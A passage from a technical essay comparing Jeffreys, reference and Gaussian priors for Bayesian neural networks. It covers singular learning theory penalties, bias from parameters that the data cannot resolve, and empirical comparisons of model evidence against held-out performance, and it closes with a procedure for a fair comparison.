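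One of Larsson's examples uses the loss a²b², which has the same shape as the one-unit network's divergence near the origin. A process that starts on one arm of the cross where this loss is zero is pulled towards the centre with a strength inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. It eventually reaches the centre and stays there, with both weights at zero. Weight decay adds an ordinary drift towards zero and multiplies the limiting distribution by a Gaussian factor, but does not change the strata. The Jeffreys prior, however, has zero density at the centre. If this description is right, ordinary noisy training behaves like inference under a positive prior, and imitating the Jeffreys prior would require adding the gradient of log √det I to every step.

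Larsson does not prove that training converges to this motion or that the pieces on different strata join into a single process. The results also require noise of equal strength in every direction, which real batches do not produce, and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

The experimental evidence is indirect. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites several studies in which changes in the estimated local coefficient during training coincided with qualitative changes in the network's behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to the stages seen in gradient training is still a conjecture. *Math for AI safety* lists this link among its open problems and proposes to settle it first for deep linear networks, where both the training path and the singularities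 have explicit formulas.

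## What happens when the weights outnumber what the data can determine

Watanabe's penalties apply to a fixed network as the number of observations grows without limit. Two of the main arguments for the Jeffreys prior, one from counting distinguishable distributions and the other from maximising the expected information, assume the same limit. Real networks are often far from this limit, with data that determine some combinations of the weights well and contain almost no information about the rest. The Jeffreys prior still gives each region a probability proportional to its full Fisher volume, including its extent in directions that the data cannot resolve.

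### One hidden unit with 24 inputs

Consider a single tanh unit with 24 inputs and a bias:

f(x) = a · tanh(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₄x₂₄).

The network has 26 weights, of which 25 are inside the tanh and one, a, multiplies its output. The derivative with respect to each of the 25 inner weights contains the factor a, so the determinant of the Fisher matrix contains a⁵⁰. The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to |a|²⁵ times a function of the other weights. If |a| is at most 1, the prior probability that |a| is below one half is (1/2)²⁶, or about 1.5 in 100 million. For the one-unit network with a single input and no bias, this probability is 1/4.

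With unlimited data, the prior's factor of |a|²⁵ does no harm. A unit with a small a responds weakly to its input weights, so the posterior for each of those weights has a width proportional to 1/|a|. Integrating over all 25 weights gives a factor of |a|⁻²⁵, which cancels the prior's factor. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* describes the same cancellation for parameters that enter a cosmological model linearly.

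The cancellation fails for weights that the data cannot determine. Suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, the other 23 inputs have standard deviations of 0.001, and no input weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. With unit noise, it would take millions of observations to learn anything about one of the 23 weights. The small spread of these inputs only multiplies the determinant by a constant, which normalisation removes, so the prior still contains |a|²⁵. The data determine b₀ and b₁, which cancels two of these factors and leaves |a|²³.

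If the data alone would put a at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, the posterior peaks at 0.79, almost three standard errors higher. A hundred times as much data reduces the standard error to 0.01 and the shift to about half a standard error. Even then, the Jeffreys prior lowers the unit's log evidence by about 14 nats compared with a prior that is flat in a over the same range. So 23 weights with no visible effect on the output change the odds by a factor of about a million.

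### The size of the bias in scientific models

*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem in terms of length. Integrating the square root of the Fisher information along a path gives its length in standard deviations, which is roughly the number of points on it that the data can tell apart. For n tosses of a coin, the path from p = 0 to p = 1 has length π√n, or 31 for 100 tosses. The data cannot resolve a direction whose length is much less than 1. Repeating an experiment 100 times multiplies every length by ten but leaves the Jeffreys prior unchanged, because normalisation removes the common factor. The prior therefore contains no information about which directions the data can resolve.

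Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, measured the resulting bias in a model of radioactive decay. The predicted signal at time t is an average of d exponentials,

y(t) = (e^(−k₁t) + … + e^(−k_d t)) / d,

and the parameters are the decay rates. They kept the data fixed, with 26 measurements between t = 1 and t = 5 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, and increased the number of rates from 1 to 26. With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26, it put the posterior mean of the predictions more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit.

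A formula in their appendix helps explain this. If the measurements are at times 1, 2, …, d, the Jeffreys density in the variables uⱼ = e^(−kⱼ) is proportional to the product of all the differences |uᵢ − uⱼ|. With 26 rates, the product has 325 factors. The density is zero wherever two rates coincide and largest where all the rates are well separated, although the data can barely distinguish 26 rates from three. A network's Jeffreys prior is also zero where two hidden units become identical.

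Abbott and Machta also calculated how much information an experiment is expected to give someone who starts from the Jeffreys prior. With 26 rates, it was less than one bit. Their other measure, bias pressure, assumes that particular parameter values are true. It is the expected amount by which the log evidence falls below the log-likelihood at those values, minus the expected information. In the worst case, bias pressure exceeded 500 bits, so the log evidence is expected to fall short by more than 346 nats. The BIC penalty, (d/2) log n, is 42 nats for 26 parameters and 26 observations, so at this sample size it can greatly understate the penalty from the Jeffreys prior.

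The bias was smaller in two models of enzyme reactions, at worst about 14 bits for three rate constants and 28 bits for eight. Sums of exponentials are especially hard to fit, so not every model with 26 parameters would have a bias of 500 bits. Abbott and Machta still expect the problem to be widespread. Many scientific models have directions 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the leading one, and resolving these would require repeating the experiment 10²⁰ times.

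Neither paper tests a neural network. Sun and Nielsen cite evidence that most eigenvalues of a deep network's Fisher matrix are close to zero and a few are large, the pattern that causes problems here. Hayden and colleagues did not find this pattern in trained image networks, but they varied the networks' hidden activity rather than their weights.

The Jeffreys prior can still work well when a model has many parameters. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023) ran a large computer experiment in which the number of coefficients grew in proportion to the number of observations. After a simple rescaling, the estimates penalised by the Jeffreys prior recovered the true coefficients with little aggregate bias, even when the maximum likelihood estimate did not exist. This result applies to the rescaled point estimate and does not show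 that the full posterior or the evidence would be reliable.

### A prior for the actual sample size

Both groups recommend choosing the prior that maximises the information expected from the n observations the experiment will actually provide. The Jeffreys prior results from the same calculation as n goes to infinity.

For a single toss of a coin, the best prior gives probability one half to p = 0 and one half to p = 1. The toss reveals which is true, so it provides one bit. Under the Jeffreys prior, the same toss provides 0.44 bits on average. As the number of tosses increases, the best prior spreads over more values of p and approaches the smooth Jeffreys density.

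The prior consists of separate points because, at the maximum, every parameter value with positive probability must give predictions with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average prediction. With limited data, this divergence is an analytic function of the parameter, so unless it is constant, it can equal a given value at only finitely many points of a bounded interval. Mattingly and colleagues found that the number of points grows roughly like L^(4/3), where L is the Fisher length of the interval. The points therefore get closer together faster than the data become more accurate.

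With two decay rates and two measurement times, the points also show which model the data can support. When the noise is large, the prior has only two points, one with both rates zero and the other with both infinite. As the noise falls, new points appear where the two rates are equal, which is a model with one parameter, and later along the other boundaries. Points appear in the interior, where both rates matter separately, only when there is very little noise. Reducing the noise from a level where one parameter matters to a level where both do takes about 50 times as much data. Mattingly and colleagues compare this to the difference between a week's data and a year's.

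Abbott and Machta found that this prior hardly changes when a model gains parameters that the data cannot resolve. In the decay model, the expected information stayed almost constant beyond three rates. They concluded that biased priors are the reason Bayesians normally need model selection, and that with the best prior one could keep all the parameters.

This does not directly determine how many hidden units a network needs. The prior selects simpler models on the boundary of the allowed parameters, but a hidden unit disappears at a = 0, in the middle of the range of a. For example, suppose f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ 1, and there will be one observation at x = 1 with unit noise. The most informative prior gives probability one half to each of w = −1 and w = 1 and none to w = 0, so it would be a poor choice for testing whether the slope is zero.

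If someone computes the prior for 100 observations and then collects 10,000, the prior's points are too far apart to use the extra data. Recalculating the prior for the larger sample changes the posterior in a way that Bayes' theorem does not describe. The prior also almost always excludes the true parameter value. Mattingly and colleagues accept this because they want the best description at the resolution of the experiment. Their position is reasonable for prediction, but it means the prior does not express a belief about the parameters.

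The expected information depends only on the distributions that the weights produce. Its definition has no determinant, so redundant weights in a network, such as those of ReLU units, do not prevent the prior from existing.

### Reference priors for image classifiers

Finding the best points is difficult with many parameters. *Deep Reference Priors* (Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari, 2022) approximates such a prior for deep image classifiers with a small set of complete networks, called particles. The particles start at random weights, and gradient descent adjusts them to increase the expected information. For a classifier, this quantity is the entropy of the particles' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It is large when each network makes confident predictions but the networks disagree.

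The calculation needs images but no labels, so Gao and colleagues could build the prior from unlabelled images and update it with a few labelled ones. Their main experiments used four particles, each a 28-layer network, and computed the information from two images at a time. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table compares its test accuracy, in per cent, with that of two established methods for learning from mostly unlabelled images.

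| Labelled images | Approximate reference prior | FixMatch | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.5 | 86.2 (with 40 labels) | 64.2 |
| 100 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| 250 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 88.9 |
| 500 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| 1,000 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 92.3 |

The method came close to FixMatch but did not beat it. More recent methods did better with few labels, and one reached 95.0% with 40 labels. However, Gao and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, while many of the published results for other methods come from much longer training.

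They also tried transferring knowledge between tasks, with 1,000 labelled images from one group of five classes and 100 from another. In one pair of vehicle tasks, their method reached 86%, compared with 66% for a network trained on the first task and then fine-tuned on the second. Part of this gain comes from unlabelled images of the second task, which fine-tuning cannot use. With those images and no data from the first task, their method reached 75%.

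These results say little about the exact reference prior, because the procedure departs from it in several ways:

- The prior assumes two observations, whatever the number of labels.
- The disagreement between particles has a weight of 0.1, whereas the definition of expected information requires 1.
- A single training objective combines the prior with the fit to the labelled images, so the particles are not draws from a prior fixed in advance.
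- Training treats some of the networks' own predictions as fixed labels. Without this device, which other methods also use, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

With 500 labelled images, the estimated information was even negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an upper bound that they substituted for one of the entropies. Increasing the number of particles from 2 to 16 made little difference to accuracy. They suggest that a few particles are enough because the networks' predictions vary in only a few important ways. The experiments show that the idea can lead to a useful training method, but they do not compare networks of different sizes or compute the evidence.

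Gao and colleagues' classifiers still appear to be the largest networks for which anyone has approximated a reference prior. Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025), in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, feed random numbers into a small neural network and train it to output parameter values with high expected information. This network only generates the prior, which they then apply to small models, such as one for counts in several categories and a probit regression. They note that computing reference priors takes more computation as the number of parameters grows.

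Their method can also enforce a constraint that makes the prior proper. In the limit of many observations, the resulting prior is the Jeffreys density multiplied by a power of a function the analyst chooses. But the choice of function then affects the evidence, much as truncation bounds do.

Cosmologists have the same difficulty with far fewer parameters than a deep network has. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (October 2026) calls the reference prior unfeasible in high-dimensional analyses because it requires ranking the parameters, deriving several conditional priors and integrating out the remaining parameters. *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026) uses a Jeffreys prior for a small group of nuisance parameters and recomputes it at every sampling step, which takes little computation compared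 with the rest of the calculation. It warns that in higher dimensions the determinant can be numerically unstable and the density can be so sharply peaked that it brings back the bias the prior was meant to remove.

### Sun and Nielsen's combined prior

In the 2021 version of their paper, Sun and Nielsen proposed a compromise between the two kinds of prior:

φ(w) ∝ exp(−‖w‖²/(2s²)) · √det(I(w) + εE).

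The first factor is a Gaussian of width s, and the second is the determinant of the Fisher matrix with εE added to it, the earlier repair for a singular matrix. If ε is much larger than the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, the determinant is almost constant and the prior is close to an ordinary Gaussian. As ε goes to zero and s to infinity, the prior approaches the Jeffreys prior, provided one exists.

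The prior is proper. If no eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix exceeds M, the determinant of the sum lies between ε^d and (ε + M)^d, so the total volume lies between

(s√(2πε))^d and (s√(2π(ε + M)))^d.

For tanh units the eigenvalues have no upper limit, but they grow slowly enough for the Gaussian factor to keep the volume finite.

However, a finite volume does not remove the bias. For the unit with 24 inputs, the prior for a is close to |a|²⁵·exp(−a²/(2s²)) when ε is very small, and this function peaks at |a| = 5s. A larger ε reduces the bias, because an eigenvalue far below ε contributes only a constant factor. Setting ε near 1/n would remove most of the weighting by directions that n observations cannot resolve. The drawback is the lack of invariance described earlier.

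Sun and Nielsen used this prior to derive a description length for deep networks. They concluded that such networks have a "negative complexity" whose size is proportional to the number of weights d and the square of the sample size n. If this were true, more weights could make a network simpler, and more data would strengthen the effect.

Their own integral formula contradicts this claim. The penalty in that formula cannot fall below −d log s, however large n is. Even this limit is negative only because the formula leaves out a term d log s that comes from normalising the prior. Restoring it gives a penalty of

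½ Σ log(1 + n s² νᵢ),

where the νᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for one observation. No eigenvalue is negative, so the penalty cannot be negative either. The growth with n² appears when they replace the logarithm by the first terms of its Taylor series, log(1 + t) ≈ t − t²/2. This approximation is good only for small t. At t = 10 the logarithm is 2.4, while the two terms give −40.

The March 2025 version replaces the combined prior with separate treatments of a Gaussian prior and the restricted Jeffreys prior described earlier. Its formula for the Gaussian prior is equivalent to the Laplace penalty that MacKay used, and it includes a proof that the complexity is never negative. "Negative complexity" now refers to a term that offsets the usual ½ log n for each poorly determined direction. This term can at most cancel the ½ log n, in which case extra weights that the data cannot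 determine leave the complexity unchanged. But the introduction still describes the model as becoming simpler as the number of parameters grows.

The 2025 version also assumes that the fitted classifier predicts every training label with certainty. Small changes in the weights then have no effect on the predictions, so the Fisher matrix at the best fit is zero and the formula gives a network of any size a penalty of zero. This penalty can be badly wrong. Suppose a logistic regression has one weight with a Gaussian prior of width one, and the data are 100 observations at x = 1, all successes. The likelihood approaches 1 as the weight goes to infinity, but the exact log evidence is −9.8, so the true penalty is 9.8 nats.

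Sun and Nielsen said in 2021 that their criterion is not meant for practical model selection. The 2025 version leaves experiments to future work and says the formula based on the Jeffreys prior is hard to compute.

### Does a Gaussian prior avoid the problem?

An independent Gaussian prior contains no determinant, so adding inputs does not change the prior for a. With a standard deviation of one, the probability that |a| is below one half is 38%, whether there is one input or 24.

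A Gaussian prior can have the opposite bias when the data do resolve the input weights. Integrating over 25 such weights gives a factor of |a|⁻²⁵, which a Gaussian prior does not cancel. If the data alone would put a at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01, this factor moves the peak about half a standard error closer to zero. The peak would not shift under the Jeffreys prior, which corrects for directions that the data resolve but introduces a bias for directions that they don't.

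In an unresolved direction, the posterior under a Gaussian prior keeps the width that the analyst chose. This is harmless as long as new inputs resemble the training inputs. But if one of the nearly constant inputs later changes by 1, the argument of the tanh gains uncertainty equal to the prior width s. With s = 1, the prediction becomes somewhat less certain. With s = 10, the hidden unit is likely to be fully on or fully off, and the data give almost no indication of which. The evidence cannot determine s for such a weight, because the weight adds nothing to the penalty under either width.

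The range of functions a Gaussian prior allows can also become too narrow. Abbott and Machta tested a prior in which the logarithm of each decay rate has a normal distribution with mean zero and width one. It did better than the Jeffreys prior when the model had many rates, but its performance also declined as they added more.

A likely reason is that the predicted signal is an average of d independent terms, so its prior standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. At t = 1 it is 0.27 with one rate and 0.05 with 26 rates, and 0.05 is half the noise in a single measurement. Changing the width of the prior cannot fully prevent this shrinkage, because each exponential lies between 0 and 1 and the standard deviation of an average of 26 independent exponentials is therefore at most 0.1. A network's output weights are not bounded in this way, so Neal's scaling can keep the spread of the output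 constant as the network grows.

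## Small networks fitted under both kinds of prior

Few experiments have fitted the same network under a Jeffreys prior and a Gaussian prior. The closest example is in *Priors for Neural Networks*, where Lee models ground-level ozone concentration as a function of the day of the year.

### Ozone under five priors

Lee plotted the posterior mean curve under five priors: a flat prior, the independence Jeffreys prior, a weight-decay prior, and two hierarchical Gaussian priors, one by Neal and one by Müller and Rios Insua. The weight-decay curve was the smoothest, and the Müller and Rios Insua curve was also smooth. The flat, Jeffreys and Neal curves followed more of the ups and downs in the data.

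Neal's prior gave one of the more flexible curves, so the plot does not separate Gaussian priors from noninformative ones. Lee writes that he picked the settings for Neal's prior and for weight decay "just as examples", and that other settings could have made Neal's curve much smoother or the weight-decay curve much rougher. The prior's width therefore matters at least as much here as its type. Lee did not score the curves on held-out data, so the example can't show which prior predicts better.

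It also provides little evidence about the Jeffreys-rule prior, because the independence version lacks the zeros that cause Watanabe's heavier penalty. The independence and weight-decay posteriors are also improper when there is only one input.

Lee's weight-decay prior is flat for the output weights, which limits how much it can smooth. With one hidden unit, the fit approaches the least-squares straight line as the prior becomes very narrow, because a huge output weight can compensate for a tiny input weight. Lee instead describes the limit as a constant at the mean of the data.

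### Five benchmarks from 2003

In *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks*, Lee compared his restricted flat prior with hierarchical Gaussian priors on test data. The table gives squared errors for the first three data sets and the percentage of cases misclassified for the other two. Brackets show the number of hidden units where Lee states it.

| Data set | Flat prior | Hierarchical Gaussian prior |
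|---|---|---|
| Robot arm position | 0.00501 (6) | 0.00549 |
| Age of abalone | 3.93 (2) | 3.89 (16) |
| House prices, in billions | 3.65 (4) | 6.10 (20) |
| Diabetes | 19.6% (1) | 20.2% (18) |
| Loan decisions | 31% (2) | 29% |

The robot arm figure on the right is Neal's. MacKay's method had an error of 0.00557, and a network that used radial basis functions as hidden units instead had an error of 0.00502. The best achievable error is 0.005 on average. By the usual large-sample formula, estimating the 32 weights of Lee's network from 200 cases should add about 0.0004 to that, so favourable noise in the test cases probably lowered his error somewhat.

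On the diabetes data, Lee's network misclassified 65 of 332 patients, about two fewer than an error rate of 20.2% implies. Logistic regression, which has no hidden units, misclassified about 66. The loan data have a much larger test set of 4,508 applications, and there the network with the hierarchical prior misclassified roughly 90 fewer.

The only large difference is on house prices, where the typical errors are equivalent to $60,000 and $78,000. This is hard to attribute to the prior, because a network with 20 hidden units can compute anything that one with four can, and about 10,000 training cases should be enough to determine its 200 or so weights. Poorly chosen hyperparameters or a sampler that had not converged seem more likely explanations.

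Lee's method was also much faster on the abalone data, taking twelve minutes for 30,000 iterations, while Neal's software took six hours for 1,000. But Lee's network had 19 weights and Neal's about 160, and the two programs used different sampling algorithms. Lee notes that his prior works with any fitting algorithm.

These results compare whole procedures, which differ in more than the prior. Lee's prior was flat, not Jeffreys. He chose the sizes of his networks with BIC, and where he reports both sizes, his networks were much smaller than the ones they were compared with. On the robot arm data, BIC gave the network with six hidden units about 98% of the posterior probability among networks with two to sixteen. Because BIC does not depend on the prior, the benchmarks do not show how a flat prior affects model selection. Lee warns that overfitting can be a bigger problem with a noninformative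 prior and advises combining such a prior with some method of model selection.

### Boston house prices and nested sampling

In *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020) used nested sampling to compute the evidence. Their data were 506 records of Boston house prices, each with 13 inputs. They fitted 49 models with 14 to 156 parameters, including any unknown prior widths, and repeated each fit on ten random splits of the data into training and test halves.

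All the weight priors were Gaussian. In one group of models, every weight had a prior width of 1 and the noise also had a standard deviation of 1. In the other, the widths and the noise level were unknown and had their own priors. Some of these models had one width for the whole network, some had separate widths for the weights and biases of each layer, and some had a width for each input to a layer.

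The table shows three of the architectures, with 31, 61 and 81 weights. The last two rows use a separate unknown width for each layer. Test error is the mean squared error after scaling house prices to variance one.

| | One layer of 2 units | One layer of 4 | Two layers of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, tanh: log evidence | −286.8 | −287.6 | −289.2 |
| Fixed width, tanh: test error | 0.275 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
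| Fixed width, ReLU: log evidence | −278.7 | −281.3 | −281.9 |
| Fixed width, ReLU: test error | 0.253 | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| Unknown widths, tanh: log evidence | −141.4 | −121.9 | −115.4 |
| Unknown widths, tanh: test error | 0.209 | 0.198 | 0.179 |

With fixed prior widths, the smallest of these networks had the highest evidence, and the three ReLU networks ranked in the opposite order on evidence and test performance. With unknown widths, the evidence order reversed. The largest network's log evidence was 26 nats higher than the smallest's, and it also predicted best. Across network sizes, Javid and colleagues found no correlation between evidence and test error when the widths were fixed, and a good correlation when each layer had its own width. They cite a similar finding by MacKay and suggest that a missing correlation is a sign that the model needs improvement.

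The weight prior is probably not the main cause of the reversal, because the second group of models also estimated the noise variance. Fixing this variance too high removes most of the log-likelihood gained from a better fit. With unknown widths, going from two units to two layers of four reduced the mean squared training error from 0.112 to 0.046. This improvement adds 8 nats to the log-likelihood of the 253 training cases if the noise variance is fixed at one, and 113 nats if it is fitted to each network.

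The linear regression baseline shows the same effect. Estimating the noise and a single prior width raised the log evidence by 93 nats but left the test error at 0.342. Squared error depends only on the average prediction, so it does not reflect the improved noise estimate. A held-out log-likelihood would have risen by about 0.2 nats per test case.

Javid and colleagues also attribute much of the jump in evidence to the noise, but they give its preferred standard deviation as 3.4 and describe this as larger than one. That can't be right when the outputs have variance one. Their networks of that size had a training error of about 0.09, which implies a noise standard deviation of about 0.3, so 3.4 is probably the reciprocal.

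Their combined result for the ten splits also calls for caution, because they averaged the evidence before taking the logarithm, which lets one favourable split dominate. If nine splits had a log evidence of −120 and the tenth had −110, this method would give −112.3, whereas the average of the logarithms is −119. They report that individual splits showed the same trends, but less clearly.

### Comparisons from 2026

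Recent work mostly compares Gaussian priors with other simple priors or with no prior. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* examined networks trained in the usual way and found that some weights had heavy-tailed distributions and that neighbouring weights in image networks were often strongly correlated. Networks whose priors had these features classified handwritten digits better than networks with independent Gaussian priors.

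Cheng and colleagues found that the prior family made little difference to predictions, but they did not report the model evidence, so their result does not apply to model selection. They chose learning rates and batch sizes by validation accuracy, and they blame this for spikes in the negative log-likelihood of their Laplace approximation.

*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) compares three versions of a regression model, with a learned Gaussian prior precision, a fixed one and no prior term, using 20 random seeds. Overall, the three tied on test log-likelihood. The learned prior scored 0.26 nats per case higher than no prior on the Boston data, 0.12 to 0.14 lower than both alternatives on a naval data set, and 0.35 lower than the fixed prior on a yacht data set. A comparison on a single data set could therefore have favoured any of the three.

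*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows why comparing a prior with the posterior distribution of the weights is not a reliable way to check the prior in large networks. The paper starts with a linear network in which M hidden units together produce a slope β. When the weights reproduce that slope, the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as M grows, and the covariance between a unit's two weights is only β/M. The posterior of a single weight then looks like the prior because the data barely constrain that weight, whether or not the prior was a good choice.

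In experiments with up to ten million posterior samples, Kobialka and colleagues saw the same pattern in many of the weights of nonlinear networks. Two networks of different sizes predicted concrete strength about equally well, although their weights had very different distributions. The weights were still correlated, so the data still had an effect.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

A fair test would change the prior and keep everything else the same:

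1. Fix the set of networks in advance, for example one to eight tanh units in a single layer. ReLU units would rule out the Jeffreys prior. Use the same inputs, data splits and prior on the noise variance throughout.
2. Fit every network under Gaussian priors with several widths, such as 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, dividing the output width by the square root of the number of hidden units.
3. Fit every network under the Jeffreys-rule prior, truncated at two or more different bounds. Add a flat prior with the same bounds. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) warns that the bounds and parameterisation of uniform priors can substantially change the evidence.
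4. Compute the log evidence by a method that does not assume a Gaussian posterior. For the Jeffreys prior, one can run nested sampling twice from a uniform distribution within the bounds, first with the likelihood multiplied by √det I and then with √det I alone. The log evidence is the difference between the two results.
5. Compute the held-out log-likelihood, which is the log probability that the posterior-averaged prediction gives to new outputs. Kobialka and colleagues found that this score levelled off after about 10 to 20 separately started sampling chains.
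6. Repeat the comparison on many splits and at several training sizes, and average the logarithms.

The last step matters because rankings can change with the amount of data. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) compares dropout with ensembles of separately trained networks on 50 random versions of each data set. On data about buildings' energy use, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 training cases, but the ensembles almost certainly were with 200.

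Instead of step 2, one can average over the prior width. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) averages over both the prior width and the noise level, which gives a single evidence value for each architecture. This is convenient for choosing a network, but it doesn't show how much the choice depends on the width.

The results should show the evidence ranking beside the held-out log-likelihood for every prior. If a new prior or width reverses the evidence ranking while the held-out scores barely change, the prior is determining the ranking. If both rankings change together, the prior has changed the networks' predictions, and the evidence may reflect a real difference. A ranking that stays the same across all widths and bounds comes mainly from the data.

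The size of a shift helps identify its cause. If a network has five more well-determined weights than its rival, making a Gaussian prior ten times wider lowers the network's log evidence relative to the rival's by about 11.5 nats. For the Jeffreys-rule prior with one input, doubling the bound on the output weights lowers the log evidence by about 2.1 nats per hidden unit.

Testing Watanabe's result requires simulated data, because the experimenter has to know which units are unnecessary. For a tanh network with one input, one output and a bias in each hidden unit, ten times as much data should, in large samples, add about 3.5 nats to the penalty for a spare unit under the Jeffreys-rule prior and at most about 1.2 nats under a Gaussian prior. Changing the Gaussian's width or the Jeffreys prior's bounds shifts these penalties by a constant, so how fast they grow with sample size can distinguish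 Watanabe's effect from that of an overly wide prior.
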